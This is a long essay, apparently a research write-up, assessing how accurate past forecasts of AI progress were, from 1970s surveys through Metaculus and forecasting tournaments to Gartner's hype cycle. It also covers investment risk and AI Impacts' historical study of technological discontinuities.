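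Other forecasts were much vaguer. In 1977, John McCarthy said the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years". A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. Of those surveyed, 27% expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Nearly three quarters therefore avoided their generation's famous mistake of expecting such machines within 20 years. But their names don't appear in histories of failed predictions, and the MIRI collection counted each large survey as a single prediction.

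This selection problem can make a field look overoptimistic when most of its researchers were not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 researchers in 1960 expected human-level AI by 1980. If 10 of those 20 published a date, but only 4 of the other 80 did, the record would contain 14 forecasts. Ten of them, or 71%, would have failed, even though 80% of the researchers had not expected human-level AI by 1980.

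The surviving predictions may not represent what most AI researchers believed. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no prediction of when human-level AI might come. AI Impacts found that people answering surveys predicted dates roughly a decade later than similar people did in public statements. The search for old predictions was also narrow. Of the 65 in the cleaned collection, 46 came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Only three dated from between 1971 and 1992, so the collection is weak evidence of what people believed during the expert-systems boom.

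People remember failed pessimists too, as Dreyfus's reputation among AI researchers shows. Claude Shannon, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, argued in 1963 that people extrapolate in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, so "our prophecies, more often than not, are far too conservative".

### Thirty-two milestones

Narrower forecasts come due sooner, and a survey that puts the same questions to everyone avoids part of the selection problem. In the 2016 survey that included the question about careers, Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine Asterisk in June 2023, compared the median answers with events. His table of dates gives these totals:

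| Result by June 2023 | Milestones | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Came four or five years before the median date | 6 | Writing simple Python programs, explaining moves in a game |
| Came within a year of it | 5 | Expert poker, the history essay |
| Overdue | 5 | Folding laundry, winning at Angry Birds, telephone banking |
| Not yet due | 16 | Assembling any Lego set, writing a bestselling novel |

Alexander counted six forecasts that erred in one direction and six that erred in the other, and judged the experts "just right". The experts had also given ranges, and only the result for Angry Birds fell outside its range.

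The even score depends on how a few milestones are judged. Later tables in the same article mark two of the six early milestones, transcribing accented speech and building a 3D model from video, as not yet achieved. Without those two, four milestones came early, three came six to twelve months late, and five were overdue. Other cases depend on how strictly the wording is read. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of human StarCraft players in 2019 but hadn't beaten the very best, so that milestone counts as overdue. A more lenient judge might also have decided that the chatbots of 2023 could translate as well as a fluent amateur.

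The experts may also have put less thought into their dates than it seems. For 15 of the 32 milestones, the median answer was 2026, exactly ten years away. Those 15 were all six of the milestones that AI reached early and nine that it hadn't reached by mid-2023. Perhaps many respondents had never thought about the question and chose a round number. Their answers also depended on the wording. The median was 2061 when they were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when they were asked about every occupation.

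The forecasts in Grace's second survey, from the summer of 2022, were much less accurate than those in the first. Nine milestones came earlier than the experts expected and none came late. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. They expected expert poker in 2027, although a program had beaten professionals in 2019. ChatGPT met five more of the milestones about three months after the survey closed, while the experts' median forecasts for those five ranged from four to ten years. The tasks they expected soonest were barely more likely to come first (a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2).

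Alexander suspects that many of the experts gave the same number of years each time. The medians moved by three years between 2016 and 2022. They wouldn't have moved if the experts had kept to their 2016 dates, and they would have moved by six years if the experts had always said "six years from now". On this account, the experts of 2016 and 2022 were about equally good at forecasting, and AI happened to arrive when the 2016 group had guessed.

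By the end of 2026, 28 of the 32 dates forecast in 2016 will have passed. A new grading could then count milestones reached late as fully as those reached early, which wasn't possible in 2023. The 2016 forecasts for mathematics already look far too late. The experts expected AI to match top competitors in the Putnam contest for undergraduates in 2051, and to prove theorems fit for leading journals in 2066. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The 2022 group gave much earlier dates, 2027 for the Putnam milestone and 2037 for the theorems.

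### Forecasters who keep score

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people forecast events and the site scores their accuracy. For yes-or-no questions it uses the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On 64 questions about AI, the median forecast of the site's users scored 0.207, and a version that gives more weight to users with good records scored 0.182. The crowd also beat a baseline that assumed no knowledge on 88 questions with numerical answers, scoring 0.096 against 0.172.

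It is hard to tell from these scores whether the forecasters were too certain. A forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right will average 0.21 on events with a 30% chance (0.3 × 0.7). Staff at Metaculus simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd on the same 64 questions, and it scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. The scores also don't show whether forecasters expected too much or too little.

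Open Philanthropy (2023) looked for that kind of bias in a tournament it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. It checked where the answers to 69 resolved questions fell within the forecasters' ranges. It found no sign of overall bias, but this was because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the value of technology companies, though this could have been chance.

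The forecasters in that tournament do seem to have been overconfident when their forecasts were too high. In those cases, the true value fell below their 10th percentile more often than it fell between their 10th percentile and their median. If their forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have fallen between the two four times as often as it fell below the 10th percentile. Some questions were also poor measures of AI progress. The computing questions, for example, included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

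Long-range forecasts on Metaculus changed a great deal. According to Alexander, the crowd's predicted date for a fairly weak form of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, rose by about 15 years, then fell again around April 2022, when Google described a larger language model called PaLM. These dates are so far apart that at least some of them must have been well off, whatever happens.

### The tournament of 2022

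In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute spent four months collecting forecasts from 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on various global risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers. AI did better than most participants expected on all four of the results in this table, which shows the probability that each group had given to what happened:

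| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups' errors are better seen as one large mistake, underrating how quickly language models would improve, because better models raised all four scores together. If the four results had been independent, the experts' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all of them would happen, and the superforecasters' figures about 1 in 32,000.

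The participants overestimated progress in clean energy, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. Many questions favored the rule because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

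Some XPT participants cited the poor record of AI forecasting as a reason to expect slow progress. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists their arguments, which included Kurzweil's failed predictions and a supposed bias towards optimism on Metaculus. People who take the outside view can therefore overcorrect, especially if they are thinking of the most memorable failures.

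The tournament's longer-term forecasts are still unresolved. The median superforecaster expected a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests in 2060, and the experts expected one in 2046. In a questionnaire afterwards, superforecasters put a 3.8% chance on a year of more than 15% world economic growth by 2070, but a 3% chance on one by 2100. The experts were less consistent, giving 16% and 10%. At least one figure in each pair must be wrong, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

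The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of experts seems to be repeating the error on benchmarks. In 2026 the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concluded from recent scores that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. By June, superforecasters had a median date of 2047 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, according to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That is 13 years earlier than the 2022 date, for a more demanding kind of system, although the two panels weren't the same people.

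### Optimists on the year 2025

Forecasters who expect rapid progress have done better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, half of whom thought machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030. Most had come to it through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, a website about AI progress. They predicted the best results at the end of 2025:

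| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

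Their one clear overestimate on a benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, may have been partly due to faulty tests, which could have kept scores down. An audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 found such tests in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, partly because the questionnaire gave a starting figure that was four months out of date. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. From the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, that would have produced at most $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

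Even specialists who followed AI daily underestimated its progress early in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a forecaster at METR reviewed the predictions she had made on 14 January for the rest of the year. By February, her software engineering forecasts already seemed to her "much too conservative".

### Cars, radiologists and AI 2027

Driverless cars are the standard example of a technology that arrived later than forecast. In 2012, as California was legalising them, Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the general public eight years later, in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road by the following year. Tesla's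 service began in Austin in June 2025, with a few cars and an employee in the passenger seat of each.

By early 2026 Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, so anyone who dismissed driverless taxis as a fantasy in 2019 was also wrong. But a city planner who relied on Brin's or Musk's dates would have lost more money than one who dismissed the technology.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar mistake about radiology. In 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years ended in 2026. Software now helps to read many kinds of scan, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading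 of images. Radiologists also decide which scans to order, talk to doctors and patients, and are responsible for the result.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks responded to this sort of optimism on 1 January 2018 with a long list of dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and space travel, which he has graded every New Year since. He has concluded that he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic. His record deserves respect because he fixed the wording in advance and has continued to report his misses. Many of his predictions, however, are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a forecast can fail only if the event happens before that year, so a forecaster can make it safer by choosing an early one. Brooks's successful forecasts of this kind are good evidence against Musk's dates, but they can't show that he knew when driverless cars would arrive.

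*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might come to automate its own development, with a superhuman programmer arriving in March 2027. When the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it estimated very roughly that measurable progress had gone at 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, the 23 months from publication to the superhuman programmer would become 35, which moves its arrival to March 2028.

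The scenario's writers had not treated its dates as certain, and they have since moved their forecasts both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a similar milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. METR's findings at Anthropic surprised the project's forecasters, among others. The forecasters had overestimated the pace of progress for 2025 in their scenario, and they underestimated it for 2026 in later forecasts.

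### Whether errors depend on the type of question

These results suggest a simple rule, that people forecast test scores too low and practical effects too early. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put it more carefully in a remark that Epoch AI quotes. He said that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but useful only as fast as the sceptics do. The scored forecasts fit this only in part:

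| Type of question | Expected too little | About right | Expected too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and contests | 2019 tournament (on average); all four results in the 2022 tournament; Cybench and OSWorld in 2025 | RE-Bench and FrontierMath in 2025 | SWE-bench Verified in 2025 |
| Money | AI companies' revenue in 2025 | – | 2019 tournament (slightly) |
| Use in the world | – | – | Driverless cars; radiologists |
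| Computing, papers and public concern | – | – | 2019 tournament; public concern in 2025 |

There is fairly good evidence that forecasters of several kinds, in different years, underestimated progress on benchmarks. Those who came closest already believed in fast progress. But most of the 2016 milestones that were reached early involved language or code, while the overdue ones were mainly games and laundry. Forecasters may therefore have underestimated language models more than AI in general.

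Revenue is the clearest exception to the rule. It measures practical use, since customers were paying for the systems, and even the optimists underestimated it by nearly half. One year's revenue from three companies isn't enough to overturn the rule, but a forecaster who applied the rule to revenue would have been even less accurate than the optimists.

The evidence on deployment and jobs is much weaker. The forecasts in the table came from people who were selling the technology or were famous for inventing it, and the forecasts became well known because they failed. No tournament or survey described here has scored a large set of forecasts about whole occupations. The surveyed researchers were hardly rash on that subject, since their median date for automating every occupation was 77 years later than their date for every task. So the difference between benchmark and deployment forecasts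 could be a difference between anonymous forecasters and people with something to promote.

Even the benchmark results are weaker evidence about forecasters' judgement than they seem, because dozens of questions about the same few years are closer to one test than to dozens. Nearly all the scored forecasts came due between 2019 and 2025, when developers kept improving language models by training them with more computing power. If that approach had stalled in 2021, the 2022 forecasters might well have overestimated progress on every benchmark at once.

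## Whether falling enthusiasm means slowing progress

Between 2019 and 2025, language models kept improving, but investors, managers and journalists lost confidence in AI at least three times. Each time, some commentators took this as a sign that the technology had stalled. Many of them cite Gartner's hype cycle, either to predict a bust or to promise a recovery.

### How Gartner draws the curve

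Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology advisory firm Gartner, noticed around 1995 that interest in a new technology tended to rise, fall, often vanish, and then return a year or two later, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*. The technology blogger David Gerard traces this pattern to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who had observed that publicity for an innovation peaks well before IT departments find it useful. Fosdick did not assume that every technology would recover.

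Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe five phases:

| Phase | What happens | Share of target users who have adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A demonstration or announcement attracts publicity, but only prototypes exist | Practically none |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Start-ups multiply, while most companies only watch | Almost none |
| Trough of disillusionment | Early trials fail in public, and suppliers merge or close | Under 5% |
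| Slope of enlightenment | Products improve and users learn what they are good for | Rising to about 30% |
| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption begins | About 30% and up |

The curve combines two others, as Pitkäranta and Hyvönen explain. A bell-shaped curve represents expectations, which soar and collapse. An S-shaped curve represents the technology's maturity, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. With invented numbers, the sum looks like this:

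| Year | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations | 14 | 100 | 61 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Maturity | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 7 | 30 | 53 |
| Hype cycle (sum) | 14 | 100 | 62 | 8 | 30 | 53 |

Between the peak in year 3 and the trough in year 6, the combined curve falls by more than 90%, while maturity grows about eighteenfold. So even in Gartner's model, a technology in the trough is still improving.

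Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus. Linden and Fenn write that the analysts go mainly by the level of hype in the early phases and give more weight to maturity and adoption later. The height of the curve therefore means different things in the early and late phases. A technology can fall into the trough because its publicity has turned negative, regardless of how its performance has changed.

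Linden and Fenn also allow for many exceptions. Text messaging skipped the peak and the trough. "Ghost" technologies work but find too few buyers. They count AI among the "phoenix" technologies, which repeatedly go through enthusiasm and disillusionment. Almost any history fits a scheme with categories like these, so the scheme is of little use for forecasting.

### Whether technologies follow it

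In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (2010), Steinert and Leifer studied Gartner's charts of 46 energy and utility technologies from 2003 to 2009. For three of these (tidal power, solar panels and cleaner coal burning), they compared Gartner's results with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and urged the firm to base it on an explicit mathematical model. In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Dedehayir and Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's databases and found inconsistencies in its reports. They still thought peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth adding to other models of how technologies develop.

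Michael Mullany, an investor, went through every one of Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* reprints his conclusion that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". He thinks people believe in the pattern because they remember the technologies that succeeded and forget the rest.

The Economist extended Mullany's work in August 2024, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to despondency to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover. Together, these estimates imply that out of 100 technologies, about 50 enter the trough and 20 of those recover. If all we know about a technology is that it is in the trough, its estimated chance of recovery is therefore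 about 40%.

That figure may be too low. Gartner profiles about 2,000 technologies a year and shows only a small selection on its chart of emerging ones, so a technology can disappear from the chart without failing. It may also survive under another name. Linden and Fenn mention that machine learning and a branch of statistics had merged into "data mining" during the 1990s, and someone counting strictly could record that as the end of machine learning. Some technologies also need ten or twenty years to complete the cycle, and those that entered the trough most recently have not had that long.

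A technology's position on the chart reflects what Gartner's analysts think of its reputation and readiness, which may be useful to a company in a hurry to sign a contract. The position does not predict whether the technology will recover, and it is an even worse guide to how much the best systems will improve over the next year.

### Four things that can move separately

When someone says AI is "slowing down", it helps to ask whether they have looked at expectations, investment, capability or adoption. Expectations are what people think a technology will do, and press coverage and share prices give a rough idea of them. Investment is the money companies and their backers spend on developing it. Capability is what the best systems can do when tested, and adoption is how widely people and firms use them.

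When The Economist's article was published, share prices, adoption, spending and capability were moving separately. Since July 2024 the share prices of Western firms leading in AI had dropped by 10%, and the proportion of American companies using AI to produce goods and services had slipped from 5.4% to 5.1%. Technology firms were nevertheless spending tens of billions of dollars on AI and promising more. Capability, by Epoch AI's index, had been rising faster since April, so a reader who inferred from the falling share prices that progress was slowing would have been wrong. Adoption later recovered, and by August 2025 the US Census Bureau's survey put the share of companies using AI at 9.7%.

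Other technologies have combined the four differently. In the internet crash of 2000, 135 large dotcom companies failed, but the fibre-optic cables that telecoms firms had laid during the boom went on to carry today's internet. Cloud computing grew without euphoria or a bust. There was euphoria about home 3D printers, but most homes still don't have one.

### Why adoption lags behind capability

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the most developed account of the gap between capability and adoption. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products, and changing how people and organisations work. Each step moves at its own speed, and the last is usually the slowest. When factories first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, they gained little. The big gains came after owners had redesigned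 their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers, which took about forty years.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. They think caution and regulation will slow adoption further in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous. They also think test scores overstate usefulness, because a bar exam tests only a small part of what a lawyer does. If they are right, slow adoption is weak evidence about how capable AI is, and the economy may not change soon even if capability improves quickly.

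*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025) replied that much of AI's spread does not depend on organisations. A doctor or programmer can start using a chatbot without waiting for an employer to redesign anything. More importantly, an AI company can use a new system in its own research immediately. If that research produces better systems, capability can accelerate even while hospitals and law firms are slow to adopt AI.

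METR's study of Anthropic attributed most of the company's speed-up to AI, which supports the reply on this last point. The history of driverless cars and radiology supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the rest of the economy. The two sides disagree most about how far research inside an AI company can go before it needs something slow from outside, such as clinical trials, new power stations or experience of how customers use a product.

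### Winters that did not come

In May 2018 the computer-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski published a blog post called *AI Winter Is Well On Its Way*. Driverless cars were in trouble, and he thought deep learning (the training of large neural networks) was giving poor returns. The models of 2018 had perhaps a thousand times as many adjustable weights as the leading image recogniser of 2012, but he doubted they were a thousand times as capable.

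He was right about driverless cars, at least for several years. His comparison of size with capability is less convincing, because nobody has defined "a thousand times as capable". In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error fell by a roughly constant percentage each time its size increased tenfold. If that pattern holds, making a model a thousand times larger reduces its error by that percentage three times. The improvement per added weight is small, but it is reliable for a company that can afford the larger model.

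Cross made a more cautious case in *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in* (The Economist, June 2020). He thought another full AI winter was unlikely, but felt "an autumnal breeze". Managers were finding AI hard to use, and a Gartner analyst thought 2020 might be the year AI started down the far side of the hype cycle. A survey of European AI start-ups had found that 40% did not seem to use any AI. Cross also argued that the technology itself was limited. Without another breakthrough, he expected language systems to keep giving only a shallow appearance of understanding, which would restrict their usefulness.

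Most of what Cross reported about adoption was accurate. His mistake was to link disappointing deployment with a technical ceiling. OpenAI had published its GPT-3 paper about two weeks before his report, and ChatGPT followed in November 2022. One can still argue that the models' understanding is shallow, but the limit on their usefulness was much further off than he thought. He had qualified his claim with "without another breakthrough", but the advance came largely from making an existing kind of model bigger.

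### The disappointment of 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. Users soon posted examples of its elementary mistakes. Many wanted the previous model back, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Critics said that progress had stalled, but METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at nearly twice what the trend up to February had implied.

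Both reactions make sense if people judge a release against what they expected. Someone who expects a gain of ten points and sees eight will be disappointed, even if the previous gain was five. OpenAI had also released several intermediate models since GPT-4, so regular users had already seen much of the improvement.

Later that month the press picked up *The GenAI Divide*, a report by MIT's Project NANDA whose headline finding was that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The report drew on interviews at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses from senior managers and a review of some 300 public projects. It found that 60% of organisations had looked at a tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production with a measurable effect. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot, and about one pilot in four succeeded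 by the report's strict standard. The report also found that employees at more than 90% of the companies used personal chatbots for work, although only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription. Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), so it had an interest in concluding that existing tools fell short.

Gartner's 2025 chart for AI put generative AI in the trough. BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025) reports that the average company spent about $1.9 million on it in 2024, but fewer than 30% of AI managers thought their chief executives were satisfied. Gartner (2025) moved its attention to AI agents, which it placed at the peak. BigDATAwire also reports that Gartner removed generative AI, reinforcement learning and AI-assisted software engineering from another of its 2025 charts. Gartner may have dropped them because they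 no longer counted as emerging. Epoch AI associates reinforcement learning with the acceleration of those years, so an investor who took its removal as a bad sign would have been mistaken.

By October the Bank of England was warning that AI companies' share prices could fall sharply. Each of the four quantities followed a different course over the next year.

Capability kept rising, and on Epoch AI's index it rose faster than in the year before. Investment rose too. In September 2026 Gartner expected worldwide AI spending to reach $2.7 trillion for the year, up 49.5% from about $1.8 trillion in 2025 (TechCentral.ie, *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*). That total includes servers, chips, devices and consulting, so it far exceeds sales of AI models. Gartner expected spending on generative AI models alone to grow by 117%, a little more than it had previously forecast.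 Todd estimates that the leading developers' revenue grew nearly fivefold in 2025 and was growing even faster in early 2026.

Adoption is harder to judge. In a Gartner survey that also asked about spending in 2025, 22% of organisations had extended AI across several business units or reorganised themselves around it. About 11% did not know what their department had spent. One survey cannot show a trend, but 22% is low given how much spending has grown. Use also varies widely by task. According to the Russian technology site ServerNews, Gartner judged that tools for writing code, making images and video, and summarising text had already reached more than half of their target market.

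### Where Gartner puts AI in 2026

Expectations, as Gartner charts them, did not recover along with spending, and the firm describes generative AI as clearly in the trough in 2026. None of the 30 generative technologies in the report that ServerNews covered had reached the plateau, not even the coding and summarising tools. In Linden and Fenn's scheme, the plateau begins at about 30% adoption, so tools that had reached more than half of their market should have been on it. Gartner evidently gave other factors more weight, and ServerNews mentions errors and intellectual property as remaining problems.

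On 28 September 2026, however, Gartner's Japanese branch put "frontier AI" at the peak of its chart for cloud computing and AI, according to ITmedia (2026). The phrase referred to the most advanced models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are generative models. The same technology can therefore be at the peak or in the trough depending on its label, the country and the chart, so "AI is in the trough of disillusionment" is almost useless as evidence that progress has slowed. Three days later, Gartner (2026) summed up its worldwide AI chart by saying that investment remained strong while AI's value to companies remained uneven, which is more informative than either placement.

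### How a crash could slow research

A loss of enthusiasm can still slow progress later. AI developers need money for chips to train models and run experiments, and for researchers who could work elsewhere. OpenAI and several competitors spent more than they earned in 2025 and relied on investors for the difference. If investors withdrew, these companies would have to buy fewer chips and cut staff, much as the leading American and British laboratories had to shrink when governments cut their grants in the 1970s.

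An example with partly invented numbers illustrates how much frozen budgets could slow progress. Suppose that the computing power used to train the best models grows fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, and that better methods make that computing power three times as effective each year, for a combined fifteenfold yearly increase. If budgets then froze, developers could still buy chips that were, say, 1.4 times as powerful each year for the same money. If methods kept improving at the same rate, the combined increase would drop to 4.2-fold a year, which is 53% of the old pace on a logarithmic scale. The true slowdown could be larger, because researchers also need computing power to find better methods.

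Several things would limit how much a crash slowed progress. Microsoft, Alphabet and other large backers can pay for research from the profits of their older businesses. Data centres under construction would still open, so capability might go on rising for a year or two afterwards. Bankrupt owners would sell their chips cheaply, which would help the surviving laboratories. But chips lose their value within several years, whereas the railway tracks and fibre-optic cables left over from earlier bubbles lasted for decades.

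The spending figures for 2026 show no such withdrawal. Gartner (2026) nevertheless warned in October that more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be exposed to write-downs by the end of 2030 if companies kept up their current pace. A company records a write-down when an asset has become worth less than the value in its accounts. The owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return.

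To earn that revenue between 2026 and 2030, with sales doubling every year, the data centres' owners would need about $270 billion in 2026 and $4.4 trillion in 2030, nearly 4% of today's world economy. Gartner expects the world to spend $2.7 trillion on AI in 2026, but much of that is the owners' own spending on equipment, so it does not bring them close to the revenue they need. AI could therefore keep improving at its present rate and still not earn enough in time to pay for the data centres. If that caused a crash, research would slow even though it had not failed.

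## How often technologies really jump ahead of trend

A sudden leap in AI is more believable if other technologies have often leapt ahead of their trends. Between 2015 and 2020, the research group AI Impacts searched for such leaps in historical records of technologies ranging from pyramids to superconductors.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last revised substantially in April 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend forward and worked out how long it would have needed to produce the same gain:

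lead in years = (new record − last record) ÷ old yearly gain − years since the last record

In their example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and the trend had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 is a gain of 200 units, or 100 years of progress at that rate. Five of those years have passed, so the new record is 95 years ahead of the trend.

If the trend grew by a steady percentage, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the records. Suppose the trend took fifty years to rise from 500 units to 600. That is an average of two units a year, but if the growth was exponential, the new record is only 74 years ahead. The researchers chose the shape of the trend by eye. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they used a straight line unless the data curved upwards, favoured an exponential in doubtful cases, and generally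 didn't look for curves that fitted better.

AI Impacts counted a lead of more than ten years over the previous trend as a discontinuity, and a lead of more than a hundred years as a large one. A trend drawn through three scattered points can produce an enormous lead, so a researcher also judged whether the new record clearly departed from a well-established trend. Only 20 of the 88 discontinuities passed this check. AI Impacts calls these "robust".

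A ten-year lead over trend is a very high bar in a fast-moving field. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so a ten-year lead would have meant 17 doublings at once. A model expected to manage one-hour tasks would instead have managed tasks that take a person about seventy years of full-time work. AI's measured progress sped up in 2024, but it has made no leap close to that size since then, so by this standard it has not had a discontinuity in that period.

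### The ten largest jumps

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, summarised the results. (Her post gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another.) Ten events put at least one trend more than a century ahead of a clear earlier path:

| Event | Record | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
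| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives by weight | about 7,000 |
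| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Another five events were clearly ten to a hundred years ahead of the previous trend. A further 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best guess at the trend, but the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to give these results much weight.

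Some of these leaps depend on a narrow choice of record. AI Impacts measured the speed of the first Atlantic telegraph by a message of 140 characters. The telegraph took sixteen hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Germany built it mainly to frighten Parisians, and perhaps nobody had wanted such a gun before.

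The 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. A leap in something that few people were trying to improve is therefore weaker evidence of a technical advance than a leap in something people had been working on for years.

### One year in a thousand, one seventh of progress

On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity. These events were rare, but they accounted for 14% of all progress because each was worth at least a century of ordinary progress. For example, if a trend gains one unit a year for a thousand years and also jumps once by 163 units, the jump supplies 14% of the total gain of 1,163 units. A jump of 100 units, the smallest that qualifies, would supply 9%.

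The trends vary widely around these averages. Of the 38 trends, 26 had no large, robust discontinuity. In the other 12, such jumps accounted for 38% of the progress. The 0.1% figure is an average of each trend's own rate, so a short modern series counts as much as one that goes back to ancient Egypt.

The yearly figure is useful for judging whether one trend will jump next year. People who follow many trends should expect to see jumps more often. With 50 unrelated trends, the chance that at least one jumps in a given year is about 5%, and news reports will focus on the one that did. The rate is also higher per record than per year, since 1.4% of new records were large, robust discontinuities. At that rate, a trend that sets ten new records has a 13% chance of at least one such discontinuity.

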